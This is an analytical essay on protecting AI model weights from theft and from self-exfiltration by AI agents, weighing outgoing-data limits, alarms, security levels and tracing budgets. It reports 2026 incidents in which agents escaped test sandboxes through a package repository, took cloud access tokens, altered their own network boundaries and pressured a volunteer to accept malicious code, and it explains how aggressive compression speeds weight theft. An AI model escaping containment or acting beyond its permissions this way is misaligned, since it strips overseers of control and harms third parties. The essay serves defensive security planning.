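| The same model, compressed fourfold | 250 GB | 25 days | 250 days |
| The same model, compressed sixteenfold | 62.5 GB | 6 days | 63 days |
| A model the size of Qwen3.5-122B | 119 GB | 12 days | 119 days |

Developers compress models only moderately because a compressed model still has to run quickly and well. A thief can compress much harder and repair the damage later with further training. Brown, Rivera and colleagues claim in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) that this allows compression of 16 to 100 times and could shorten a theft from months to days.

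The evidence for the upper end of that range is thin. Brown and colleagues ran full tests on only two small models. The 1.5-billion-parameter model lost 1.6 percentage points on a standard knowledge test at sixteenfold compression. The 7-billion-parameter model, which got much less repair training, fell from 70.5 to 48.5 percent at a milder compression. The researchers expect larger models to compress better, but they base this on how closely the compressed numbers match the originals, not on tests of what the larger models could still do. It seems prudent to plan for sixteenfold compression and to treat a hundredfold as possible.

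Brown and colleagues also tried to make the weights harder to steal. Training a model to resist compression made it only 3 to 10 percent harder to compress. Another defence keeps rearranging the weights so that pieces taken at different times don't fit together, but the researchers found a way to undo much of the rearrangement. The limit on outgoing data is therefore the more dependable defence.

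### Telling weights from ordinary traffic

The 10-gigabyte daily limit in the calculation has to apply only to unexplained traffic, because a popular service sends out far more than that. Brown and colleagues estimate that an average user of a text-only service receives about 30 kilobytes a day. With 100 million users, that comes to 3 terabytes a day, three times the size of the model in the example. A 10-gigabyte limit on all traffic would be enough for about 333,000 users. If each user also received one image a day, the traffic would be about 50 times greater.

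A developer with many customers has to account for its normal outgoing traffic and limit the rest. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends matching every message that leaves an inference server to a request that came in. A thief could still send requests and hide stolen data in the replies, but checking that the model would really have produced those replies leaves less room for this. Text also compresses much better than weights do, so a developer can compress the answers and set a tighter limit on outgoing data. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* goes further with a design in which the most capable model sends only very short answers to a weaker model, which then writes the full text.

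Strict limits on outgoing data suit unreleased models better than released ones. Only a small number of OpenAI staff used the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack. If 1,000 agents running such a model each sent out one megabyte of text a day, they would send 1 gigabyte in total, and the developer could cap that amount without having to explain any of it. Unreleased models are often a developer's most capable, so the strictest limit would be most useful for them as well as least burdensome.

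### What an alarm adds

A limit on outgoing data only delays a theft, and the delay is useless if nobody notices the transfer before it finishes. If an alarm has the same chance *p* of detecting the transfer each day, a transfer lasting *T* days finishes undetected with probability (1 − *p*)*ᵀ*.

| Length of the transfer | Finishes unnoticed if *p* is 2% | Finishes unnoticed if *p* is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
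| 6 days | 89% | 99% |
| 25 days | 60% | 98% |
| 100 days | 13% | 90% |
| 1,000 days | Almost never | 37% |

Brown and colleagues use 0.1 percent in their model because they assume a careful thief would avoid attention. With detection this weak, even a leak that takes three years has a fair chance of success.

An alarm based on the running total of unexplained outgoing data is better than a daily chance of noticing something odd. Suppose the developer's equipment raises an alarm when the total reaches 50 gigabytes. If a one-terabyte model is leaving at 10 gigabytes a day, the alarm goes off after five days, 95 days before the copy is complete. If the model has been compressed sixteenfold, only 30 hours are left. That is enough time to cut a connection, but not if the response takes eleven days to begin, as OpenAI's did in July. At the same rate, 110 gigabytes could leave in those eleven days,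 which is about a ninth of the uncompressed model but more than all of the compressed one.

The limit and the alarm are more useful together. On an unrestricted connection of one gigabit per second, 225 gigabytes could leave in the 30 minutes that OpenAI now gives its staff to rule out a false alarm. Under a limit of 10 gigabytes a day, the loss would be about 0.2 gigabytes. Brown and colleagues assume that part of a model is worth far less to a thief than the whole, so even stopping a transfer late may prevent most of the harm.

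All of this requires someone to act on the alarm. OpenAI's on-call staff let the 27 June alert pass, and about a month earlier one of the company's teams had noticed agents reaching the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some signs and failed to act on others. For servers that hold weights, cutting the connection automatically and investigating afterwards would be safer. But customers would then lose the service at every false alarm, so developers have a commercial reason to leave the decision to people.

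### Security levels and official commitments

*Securing AI Model Weights* drew on interviews with 32 experts and sorted security into five levels by the attackers a developer could withstand. *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and model weights, explains three of them. Level 1 keeps out amateurs, level 3 is meant to stop criminal groups and disloyal insiders, and level 5 is meant to stop a government that has made the developer a priority target. Thiergart and colleagues describe a level 5 attack as comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion.

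The scale was designed around human thieves. The draft standard counts an AI system that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider threat, and many of the same barriers would apply to it, but this version contains no measures specifically against misaligned models. Such measures matter because background checks and the fear of prison don't work on an AI, and hundreds of copies can look for a way out at once. However, a developer can record everything an agent does, which no employer can do with its staff. Security specialists interviewed for Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* recommend doing this and giving agents as few permissions as possible.

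The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI explicitly mentions self-exfiltration. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the code's rules on insider threats include putting sandboxes around models to reduce this risk, as well as background checks, staff training and checking training data for tampering. The code is voluntary and is only one way of complying with the AI Act. The experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* assumed that the obligations behind it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. A sandbox is a modest requirement, since agents got out of several in 2026. It would be more effective combined with a limit on outgoing data.

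Developers' own measures go further in some respects. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* reports that Anthropic limits outgoing data as a safeguard against exfiltration. In its August 2026 plan, OpenAI restricts research systems to a short list of approved destinations and checks the permitted connections for unusual volumes and signs of exfiltration. It also monitors agents' written reasoning for plans to take data out. These checks and this monitoring are useful, but an alarm for unusual volumes is weaker than a hardware limit because it gives no protection if it fails to go off.

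### Why containment failed in 2026

The incidents of 2026 had different causes, which call for different remedies.

At OpenAI, agents escaped mainly through unknown flaws in a service they were allowed to use. The network controls blocked at least one direct attempt to reach the internet, on 9 July, but the agent then got out through the package repository, which was inside the barrier and could fetch files from outside. Repairing one flaw didn't help for long. OpenAI brought a rebuilt repository online early on 6 July, and agents found another way through it within 47 hours. Any service that agents can reach and that has its own outside connection therefore has to be as secure as the rest of the barrier.

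Anthropic's and Meta's models didn't need such a flaw in their tests, because someone had left the internet connection open. Axios reports a similar mistake from 2019, when a misconfigured firewall let a prototype agent from the security company Horizon3.ai leave a founder's home network and start scanning other systems. Staff could easily catch such mistakes by having a harmless program try to contact an outside server from inside the environment before each test, and canceling the test if it succeeds. To check whether weights could get out, they could try to send out a large dummy file. The draft standard builds on US government security controls that already call for regular exfiltration tests.

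A case at AISI was different because the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access. Potter reports in *The OpenAI agents didn’t go rogue. They went out of scope, together* that AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs. In the most serious sequence, an agent invented online identities and pressed a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project, but the volunteer refused. The only limits on the agents' actions were in their instructions, and Potter, who works for a security company, concludes that instructions are not a security boundary.

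Models' own judgement didn't reliably stop them either. In Anthropic's three cases, the newest model stopped once it decided that its target was real, but the older Opus 4.7 continued after seeing evidence that its target was real. Better training may make models stop more often, but a developer can't rely on that for an unreleased model whose behaviour it is still measuring.

### What the failures imply for servers that hold weights

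All these failures happened in test environments, which give agents tools and let them run their own code. A server that holds weights has a much narrower job, so it can run without most of the software that the agents exploited, and unusual traffic should stand out. The incidents therefore show less about these servers than the headlines suggested.

Several barriers may not always be several times better than one. Suppose an escape has to get past three barriers, each of which fails 10 percent of the time. If they fail independently, all three fail in 0.1 percent of attempts. But if there is also a 5 percent chance that an agent gains control of a system that manages all three, the chance of escape rises to about 5.1 percent, roughly 50 times as high. On 19 July, agents obtained access tokens for the services that managed OpenAI's cloud identities and stored its secrets. They also created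 new public entry points into its cloud environment, changing the boundary that was supposed to contain them. OpenAI's report therefore calls for barriers that are independent of one another, and the company is adding controls to stop research systems from altering their own network limits.

A second problem is that weights may be kept in less secure places. OpenAI had to remove copies of the prototype from other research locations after the incident, and *Security* mentions that developers' weights are sometimes still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, although this is probably becoming rarer. Even the best enclave is of little use if last week's version of the model is on an ordinary file server. Keeping an inventory of every copy may reduce the risk more than adding another barrier around the main one.

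### What the barriers leave out

These barriers keep large files in. They don't stop a harness that runs elsewhere and calls the model with stolen credentials, because its traffic looks like a customer's. They also do little to keep small amounts of information in. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that the know-how behind a model can't be isolated the way weights can, and that someone can pass on part of it in a short conversation. An agent could send out a few pages on how to train a better model and stay far below any practical limit on outgoing data. Limits on network traffic also don't stop an employee from carrying out a drive, so the draft standard adds personnel checks and bars anyone from entering the most sensitive areas alone.

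Once a developer has published a model's weights, guarding its own copies no longer prevents anything, as RAND noted in 2024. Moonshot AI, whose Kimi K2.5 anyone can download, was among the companies whose agents broke out of containment in 2026. A sandbox still protects other people's computers from such a model, but it can't keep the weights from escaping because they are already public.

Even a perfect barrier protects only one developer's models. Suppose ten companies have equally dangerous models. Nine each have a 1 percent chance of a weight escape in a given year, and the tenth has a 20 percent chance. The chance of at least one escape is about 27 percent. If the nine careful companies cut their risk tenfold, that chance falls to 21 percent. If the careless one halves its risk instead, it falls to 18 percent. The draft standard requires special buildings and custom hardware, so the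 companies most likely to adopt it are probably not the ones that most need to improve.

### The cost to research

Strict barriers slow the people who build the models. Under the draft standard, code has to be tested and signed before it can run near the weights. If that took two hours each time, a researcher who now tries ten changes in an eight-hour day could try four. Researchers who study a model's internal workings would have to work inside the enclave because they need the weights. Any transfer above the data limit would have to travel on an encrypted drive. Thiergart and colleagues admit that this may make it infeasible to train one model across several sites, and ask for ways to avoid the problem.

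After the July incident, OpenAI removed the package repository from its agents' research environment, although some of their work needed outside software. Its remaining research needs case-by-case approval to fetch live web pages. But weak barriers also take time away from research. OpenAI had to rebuild a computing cluster, a database and storage systems, and its researchers lost the use of the prototype.

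Developers can't put all of this off until a dangerous model arrives, because secure buildings and processors take years to plan. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to prepare early enough to be able to impose the full restrictions within six months of deciding to. Until then, ordinary research would be spared the full restrictions. But somebody has to recognise in time that a model needs them, and the tests that would reveal this may be dangerous. OpenAI's prototype broke out during a test of its ability to break into computers.

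## Dividing a security budget between prevention and tracing

Money and research time that go into barriers can't also go into tracing, so a developer has to compare what each would save. Let *p* be the chance that a model's weights escape in a given year. Let *q* be the chance that tracing leads to the copy's removal before it does serious harm, and let *H* be the harm it does otherwise. The expected loss is

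*p*(1 − *q*)*H*.

Nobody has good estimates of these quantities, so the figures used with the formula here are only illustrative. With *p* at 2 percent and *H* at $1,000 million, the results in millions of dollars are:

| Starting *q* | Expected loss | Purchase | New loss | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18 | Halve *p* to 1% | 9 | 9 |
| 10% | 18 | Double *q* to 20% | 16 | 2 |
| 60% | 8 | Halve *p* to 1% | 4 | 4 |
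| 60% | 8 | Raise *q* to 90% | 2 | 6 |

A barrier that cuts *p* by a fraction *a* lowers the loss from *p*(1 − *q*)*H* to *p*(1 − *a*)(1 − *q*)*H*, which saves *a* times the old loss. Better tracing that cuts 1 − *q* by a fraction *b* saves *b* times the old loss. If both cost the same, the better purchase is the one that cuts its factor by the larger proportion. Doubling *q* from 10 to 20 percent saves much less than halving *p*, because it lowers 1 − *q* only from 90 to 80 percent, or by one ninth. Raising *q* from 60 to 90 percent cuts 1 − *q* by three quarters. A developer that starts with a *q* of 10 percent would have to raise it to 55 percent to match a halving of *p*.

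Whether a tracing programme is worth its cost depends on how long the harm takes to prepare. If the programme cuts the average survival of a copy from 20 days to 10, and the daily risk of removal is constant, it reduces the expected loss by about 5 percent for a crime that takes a day to prepare and by about 78 percent for a project that takes 30 days.

### Unknown chances and irreversible harm

The rule needs only the proportions *a* and *b*, which are easier to estimate than *p* and *q*. A developer can count how many simulated thefts a new barrier stops without knowing how often real ones will happen. But the simulated thief may be less capable than the model the developer is worried about, and both *p* and *q* probably depend on the model's abilities.

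Suppose a developer thinks its next model is equally likely to be weak or highly capable, and that an escaped copy would cause a $1 billion loss unless tracing stopped it. A weak model would have a 1 percent chance of escaping, and tracing would stop it 60 percent of the time. For a highly capable model, those figures would be 3 percent and 10 percent. Using the average chance of escape (2 percent) and the average chance that tracing works (35 percent) gives an expected loss of $13 million. The correct figure is $15.5 million, because the highly capable model accounts for three quarters of the escape risk, which lowers the chance of stopping an escaped copy to 22.5 percent.

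High capability may also make new barriers less effective. A barrier might halve the weak model's chance of escape but cut the capable model's by only a tenth. For the same price, better tracing might raise *q* from 60 to 90 percent for the weak model and from 10 to 12 percent for the capable one. The barrier would cut the expected loss by $2.35 million and the tracing by $1.8 million, so prevention still saves more, though not by much. Either way, more than $13 million would remain, nearly all of it from the capable model. The developer might do better to limit what that model can reach, or to delay running it.

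Estimates of *H* vary even more. In Apollo Research's *Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) found twelve scenarios in the literature that were concrete enough for them to estimate the damage in dollars. The estimates ranged from $30 billion to $550 trillion, the figure for human extinction. How much is worth spending in total depends heavily on where *H* falls in this range. If *H* is the same whichever copy escapes, it multiplies the savings from each purchase equally, so it doesn't change which of two equally priced purchases is better. A higher *H* can still change how a developer divides its budget, because it justifies a larger budget, which can cover measures that a smaller one would leave out.

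It may be reasonable to pay more than the expected loss to avoid irreversible harm. An insurer can average a $1 billion loss over many clients and years, but nobody can average out a loss from which society never recovers. This favours prevention if the copies that could do irreversible harm are also the hardest to find, which seems likely. It doesn't favour prevention automatically, because *q* counts only copies removed in time, and removing those also avoids the harm.

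The formula also leaves out what a developer learns from an escape. Suppose an unknown flaw let a copy out, and the chance of another escape in the following year is 50 percent if the developer doesn't find the flaw and 2 percent if it does. With *q* at 10 percent, being able to find the flaw is worth

0.02 × (0.50 − 0.02) × 0.9 × $1,000 million ≈ $8.6 million,

which is nearly as much as halving *p*. Most of that value comes from logs, because a fingerprint doesn't show how a copy got out. A developer that knew of the escape but not the route could also shut down its systems until it found the flaw, so the figure is probably too high for a cautious company.

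### How much to spend in total

Economists have a standard starting point for the size of a security budget. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, consider a company that wants to protect one set of information. Let *v* be the chance that an attack succeeds without further spending, *L* the potential loss, already adjusted for the chance that anyone attacks, and *S*(*z*, *v*) the chance of success after the company spends *z*. The net benefit of spending *z* is

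[*v* − *S*(*z*, *v*)]*L* − *z*.

The net benefit of security spending is greatest where one more dollar reduces the expected loss by one dollar. Gordon and Loeb assume that each dollar reduces the expected loss by less than the one before and that no amount buys perfect safety. For two broad families of the function *S*, they prove that a company should never spend more than 1/*e*, or about 37 percent, of the loss it would expect without the extra security. For the simplest member of one family, *v*/(α*z* + 1), where α measures how productive the spending is, the limit is 25 percent.

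To apply this to weight escape, suppose that spending *z* million dollars on prevention divides *p* by 1 + *z*. Starting from an expected loss of $18 million, the first million saves $9 million, the second saves $3 million and the third saves $1.5 million. A fourth would save only $0.9 million, less than it costs, so the developer should stop at three. If another million could then raise *q* from 10 to 20 percent instead, it would save $0.5 million and wouldn't be worth spending either.

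If *H* is ten times as large, the expected loss starts at $180 million, and $8 million of prevention reduces it to $20 million. A ninth million would save $2 million if spent on prevention and $2.2 million if spent on tracing, so tracing becomes the better use of it. Higher stakes therefore justify spending on both, because the best barriers are already in place by the ninth million.

Gordon and Loeb's main lesson, that a buyer should judge a security measure by how much it reduces the expected loss and not by how large the danger is, applies well here. In one family of their models, very vulnerable information is so expensive to protect that a company should spend nothing extra on it. With a potential loss of $400,000 and one particular value of α, which measures how productive security spending is, extra security is worth buying only if the information's vulnerability, *v*, is between roughly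 10 and 70 percent. By the same reasoning, a tracing programme might do more good against moderately capable copies than against highly capable ones, even though the highly capable ones are more dangerous.

The 37 percent limit doesn't apply here. Gordon and Loeb explicitly exclude catastrophic losses and the protection of national or public assets, because they assume a company that cares only about its average result. They also assume that security has no fixed costs, but a half-finished secure building protects very little. Mathematicians later extended the limit to many more functions relating spending to the risk of a breach, but *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) also cites two papers with exceptions. If one of the original conditions is relaxed, the best level of spending can reach 100 percent of the expected loss.

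Another difference is that Gordon and Loeb treat the chance of an attack as fixed, since a company can't usually influence who wants to rob it. But an AI developer trains the potential attacker and decides which tools it gets, so it can affect that chance.

### The case for putting nearly everything into prevention

The case for spending almost the whole budget on prevention starts with the first rows of the table. If *q* is low, tracing has to improve enormously to compete, and much of that improvement depends on hosts, courts and foreign governments. The developer controls its own servers, so it can put barriers around them without anyone else's permission, and those barriers also stop human thieves.

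Exercises at RAND give this view some support. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario in which participants played the US president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Many participants thought that current capabilities were insufficient, and that an effective response might be nearly impossible because the agents had already spread so far. However, the scenario began with the agents already widespread, so it provides little evidence about how well a government would respond to a single copy on the first day after its escape.

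Some prevention is also cheap. Stix and colleagues recommend limiting where and for what purpose an AI system is used, what resources it can reach, and what it is authorised to do with them. An agent that can open cloud accounts and manage credentials can use them to get more computing power or raise its own privileges. If its task doesn't require those tools, the developer can withhold them. AI research, which Stix and colleagues count among the high-stakes uses, is also where a developer's own agents are likely to work closest to the weights. The main drawback of such limits is inconvenience, so they belong near the top of almost any budget.

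But Stix and colleagues doubt that the limits will last. As AI systems become more useful, companies will have stronger commercial reasons to give them more access, and a sufficiently advanced system might persuade people to grant it access or find a way around the limits. *p* would then rise even if a developer's barriers stayed the same.

Spending nothing on tracing has another problem. If *p* stays at 2 percent a year, the chance of at least one escape within ten years is about 18 percent. If a copy escaped, a developer that had prepared only for prevention would have to find out whom to call at each hosting company while the copy was running.

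### The case for several layers

Stix and colleagues favour defence in depth, which means using several safeguards so that if one fails, another can still work. They argue that even an AI system with exactly the goals its developer intended could malfunction in unforeseen ways. They therefore want testing, monitoring and technical controls, along with emergency plans that are easy to carry out.

The best reason to include tracing is that it can fail independently of the other layers. An agent that has taken over a developer's cloud accounts still hasn't gained access to the records of an unrelated hosting company. In the earlier example of three barriers under one management system, nearly all of the 5.1 percent chance of escape came from an agent gaining control of that system. Adding a fourth barrier of the same kind under that system would remove less than 2 percent of that risk, because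 the agent could switch off all four. Tracing that works only 10 percent of the time would reduce the expected loss by 10 percent.

This is a good argument for a modest amount of tracing, but it is an equally good argument for an independently managed barrier. A hardware limit on outgoing data, placed where the agent can't reach it, also keeps working if the management system is lost, and it acts before the copy gets out.

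The general advice to use several layers is also weak because it fits almost any budget. A developer that spends 99 percent on barriers and one that spends half on tracing can both claim to follow it. Stix and colleagues argue that once AI systems have enough access and ability to cause a loss of control, society will probably face one eventually, but they don't estimate how likely any scenario is. Over an unlimited period, even a tiny constant risk becomes close to a certainty. But a budget covers only a few years, and in that time it matters a great deal whether the risk is 2 percent or 0.02 percent.

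### The case for more preparation to respond

Gruetzemacher objects that most of the literature covers alignment (giving AI systems the goals people want) and prevention, while very little explains what to do once a system is outside human control. If spending is similarly skewed, the first dollars spent on response could achieve a lot, because nobody has yet bought the obvious things.

He divides a response into containment, which stops the system from operating freely, and neutralisation, which removes the threat. If authorities lifted containment before neutralising the system, it could operate freely again. He also wants "circuit-breakers", automatic shutdowns that people set up in advance and can reset quickly, like the trading halts on a stock exchange. He thinks organisations could install these now with fairly little political difficulty.

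But the cheap part of his plan, the circuit-breakers, is the least suited to an escaped copy. He designed them for accidental losses of control, such as many AI systems interacting faster than people can follow. For a system that deliberately resists, he recommends measures that escalate from closer monitoring to shutting down networks or power, and these need authorisation at the national security level. A copy hiding from investigators is deliberately resisting, so it calls for these more expensive measures.

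Gruetzemacher's other main proposal is resilience, which includes securing food supplies, medicines and electricity against long disruptions. This lowers *H* in the formula, and cutting *H* by a quarter likewise saves a quarter of the expected loss. Officials might also order a shutdown sooner if they knew hospitals could get through it, which would raise *q*. Much of this preparation would be useful in an epidemic or after a storm, even if no AI system ever escaped.

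His framework leaves out detection, and he expects a response to work even where detection is poor. That is hard to accept for a single quiet copy, because nobody can respond to something they haven't noticed. A larger response budget also doesn't necessarily mean more money for fingerprints. Officials can cut off a network or a data centre without recognising a particular model, although recognising it would help them shut down less.

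### What expert surveys add

Two surveys of experts are relevant to this disagreement, but neither settles it. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) used the Delphi method, in which a panel answers the same questions over several rounds and can revise its answers. In January and February 2025, 24 US-based experts assessed 11 categories of legal and policy measures. They rated incentives to find and disclose risks, and voluntary safety standards, as the most promising. They rated mandatory audits, mandatory standards and government restrictions on who may do what as the least promising. The experts grew more sceptical over the rounds, and thought comprehensive federal action unlikely within five to ten years.

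*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) surveyed 76 experts about 27 measures. Three stood out: independent pre-release audits, pre-release risk assessments, and the sharing of incident reports and security information. The support for audits conflicts less with the Delphi study than it seems to, because this larger survey asked whether a measure would work and was technically feasible, while Romanosky and colleagues asked about laws and policies that would give developers an incentive to act. An audit can be useful even if a law requiring it is unlikely to pass.

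Neither survey compared tracing with prevention. Both took place before the break-in at Hugging Face, which may have changed some of the experts' minds about what governments will do. Respondents in both surveys supported telling others about risks and incidents, which helps with prevention and response.

### Spending that serves both aims

If a measure cuts *p* by a fraction *a* and 1 − *q* by a fraction *b*, it cuts the expected loss by the fraction 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). Suppose better logs cut *p* by 20 percent, because an alarm based on them interrupts some transfers, and cut 1 − *q* by 10 percent, because investigators start sooner. The expected loss then falls by 28 percent, so at the same price the logs are a better purchase than a barrier that cuts *p* by 25 percent and doesn't improve tracing.

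| Measure | Before the weights have left | After a copy is outside |
|---|---|---|
| Records of outgoing data that agents can't alter | An alarm can stop the transfer | They show when the copy left and how much of it |
| An inventory of every saved version | Staff can find and delete stray copies | Investigators know which versions to compare with a suspect |
| A rehearsed response | Staff cut the connection sooner | Staff already have contacts at hosting companies |
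| Reports of near misses | Other developers can fix the same flaw | Hosts know what to look for |

Rehearsal is probably the most neglected of these relative to its cost. Somani and colleagues found that companies' published safety frameworks set no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. They recommend that developers define how alarms are escalated and test this in regular exercises. A few days of staff time each year could expose the kind of delay that left OpenAI's agents on the internet for eleven days before the company began to respond.

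A company also needs to agree on what counts as an emergency. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes watching for seven warning signs, including deception, attempts to avoid shutdown and unauthorised acquisition of resources. It sorts the evidence into levels from 0, for normal operation, to 5, where corrective measures no longer work. The scale is a useful start, but the events of July 2026 would be hard to place on it. Level 1 covers signs seen only in research or controlled tests, and level 4 includes measurable harm, but OpenAI's agents measurably harmed a real company during a test. A developer that used the scale to decide when to wake people up should set the level by the harm, wherever the incident started.

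### Whether a cheap fingerprint is worth having

A cheap fingerprint can pay for itself even when *q* is small. Suppose a developer pays $50,000 a year to calculate natural fingerprints of its models and store them safely. With *p* at 2 percent and *H* at $1 billion, each percentage point added to *q* saves $200,000. The fingerprints cover their cost if they raise *q* by a quarter of a point, for example from 10 to 10.25 percent.

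That small gain is zero if no host will compare a suspect model with the fingerprint, or if a checksum would have worked just as well. The fingerprint is worth its cost when someone has altered the weights and an investigator has obtained them anyway.

Calculating natural fingerprints in advance also lets a developer delete old weights it no longer needs. If it keeps the fingerprint and a checksum, which are tiny, it can still recognise a copy of the deleted weights. A developer that waits to calculate fingerprints has to keep every version of the model, and each stored version could be stolen. After deleting the weights, the developer can't apply a better fingerprinting method invented later, but for a dangerous model with no further use, deletion is probably worth that loss.

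Planted fingerprints are less clearly worth the money, because they require extra training for every version that might escape, and the developer has to check that this training hasn't damaged the model. Large-scale scanning costs far more. A scanning programme that cost $100 million a year could never pay for itself in this example, because even raising *q* from 0 to 100 percent would save only $20 million. If *H* were $100 billion, the programme would break even by raising *q* five percentage points.

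Even the cheapest fingerprint can do harm if it makes managers complacent. Suppose it raises *q* from 10 to 11 percent, but the company relaxes a little and *p* rises from 2 to 2.1 percent. The expected loss goes up from $18 million to about $18.7 million. A developer should therefore buy fingerprints in addition to its barriers, and never postpone a barrier because it has fingerprints.

### A government's budget

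A government, unlike a company, cares about harm to everyone and about models from every developer. *Investing in Cybersecurity* describes an extension of the Gordon–Loeb model in which a breach also hurts outsiders. The best level of spending for society is then higher than the best level for the company, so companies need a further incentive to reach it. In the two examples with different values of *H*, a developer that would have to pay $1 billion of a $10 billion disaster stops after $3 million of prevention and buys no tracing. A government that counts the whole $10 billion would want at least $9 million spent, with the ninth million going to tracing.

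Tracing is also easier to justify when many developers share it. Suppose a tracing service costs $10 million a year and raises *q* by ten percentage points. For one developer with a *p* of 2 percent and an *H* of $1 billion, it saves $2 million, which is less than it costs. If it covers ten such developers, it saves $20 million. An industry body or a government could pay for it, but each company would prefer the others to pay. The service would also help with an escape from a developer that had bought neither barriers nor fingerprints, provided someone could obtain a reference copy.

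Governments can use attribution to decide how to respond to an attack, a benefit that a developer's budget hardly reflects. In the exercises that Smith and colleagues describe, participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI agent. They prioritized fast technical analysis, tougher infrastructure and a detailed plan made before the crisis. Retaliating against the wrong country could do more damage than the original attack, so even slow and expensive attribution might be worth paying for. If investigators had seized a machine with the weights on it, they could use a fingerprint to identify which model was running, but not whether a foreign government had started it.

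Official plans have begun to cover AI incidents. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents beside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). The listing shows that officials take the possibility seriously, but not how much money or staff they have assigned to it. In the US, the think tank CNAS (2025) recommends that the government improve its awareness of emerging AI risks, its ability to adapt policy quickly and its readiness for incidents.

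All of this depends on the government learning of incidents. Somani and colleagues suggest that governments consider mandatory incident reports and protect employees who disclose problems. The EU already has a reporting duty, but it has gaps. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* notes that OpenAI did not report an incident in May 2026 involving RubyGems, a public registry of software packages. The company also has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. LawAI thinks legal uncertainty about the duty may be part of the reason. Clarifying the rule would cost a government very little compared with a scanning programme, and without reports from developers, the people running the scans might not know which model to look for.
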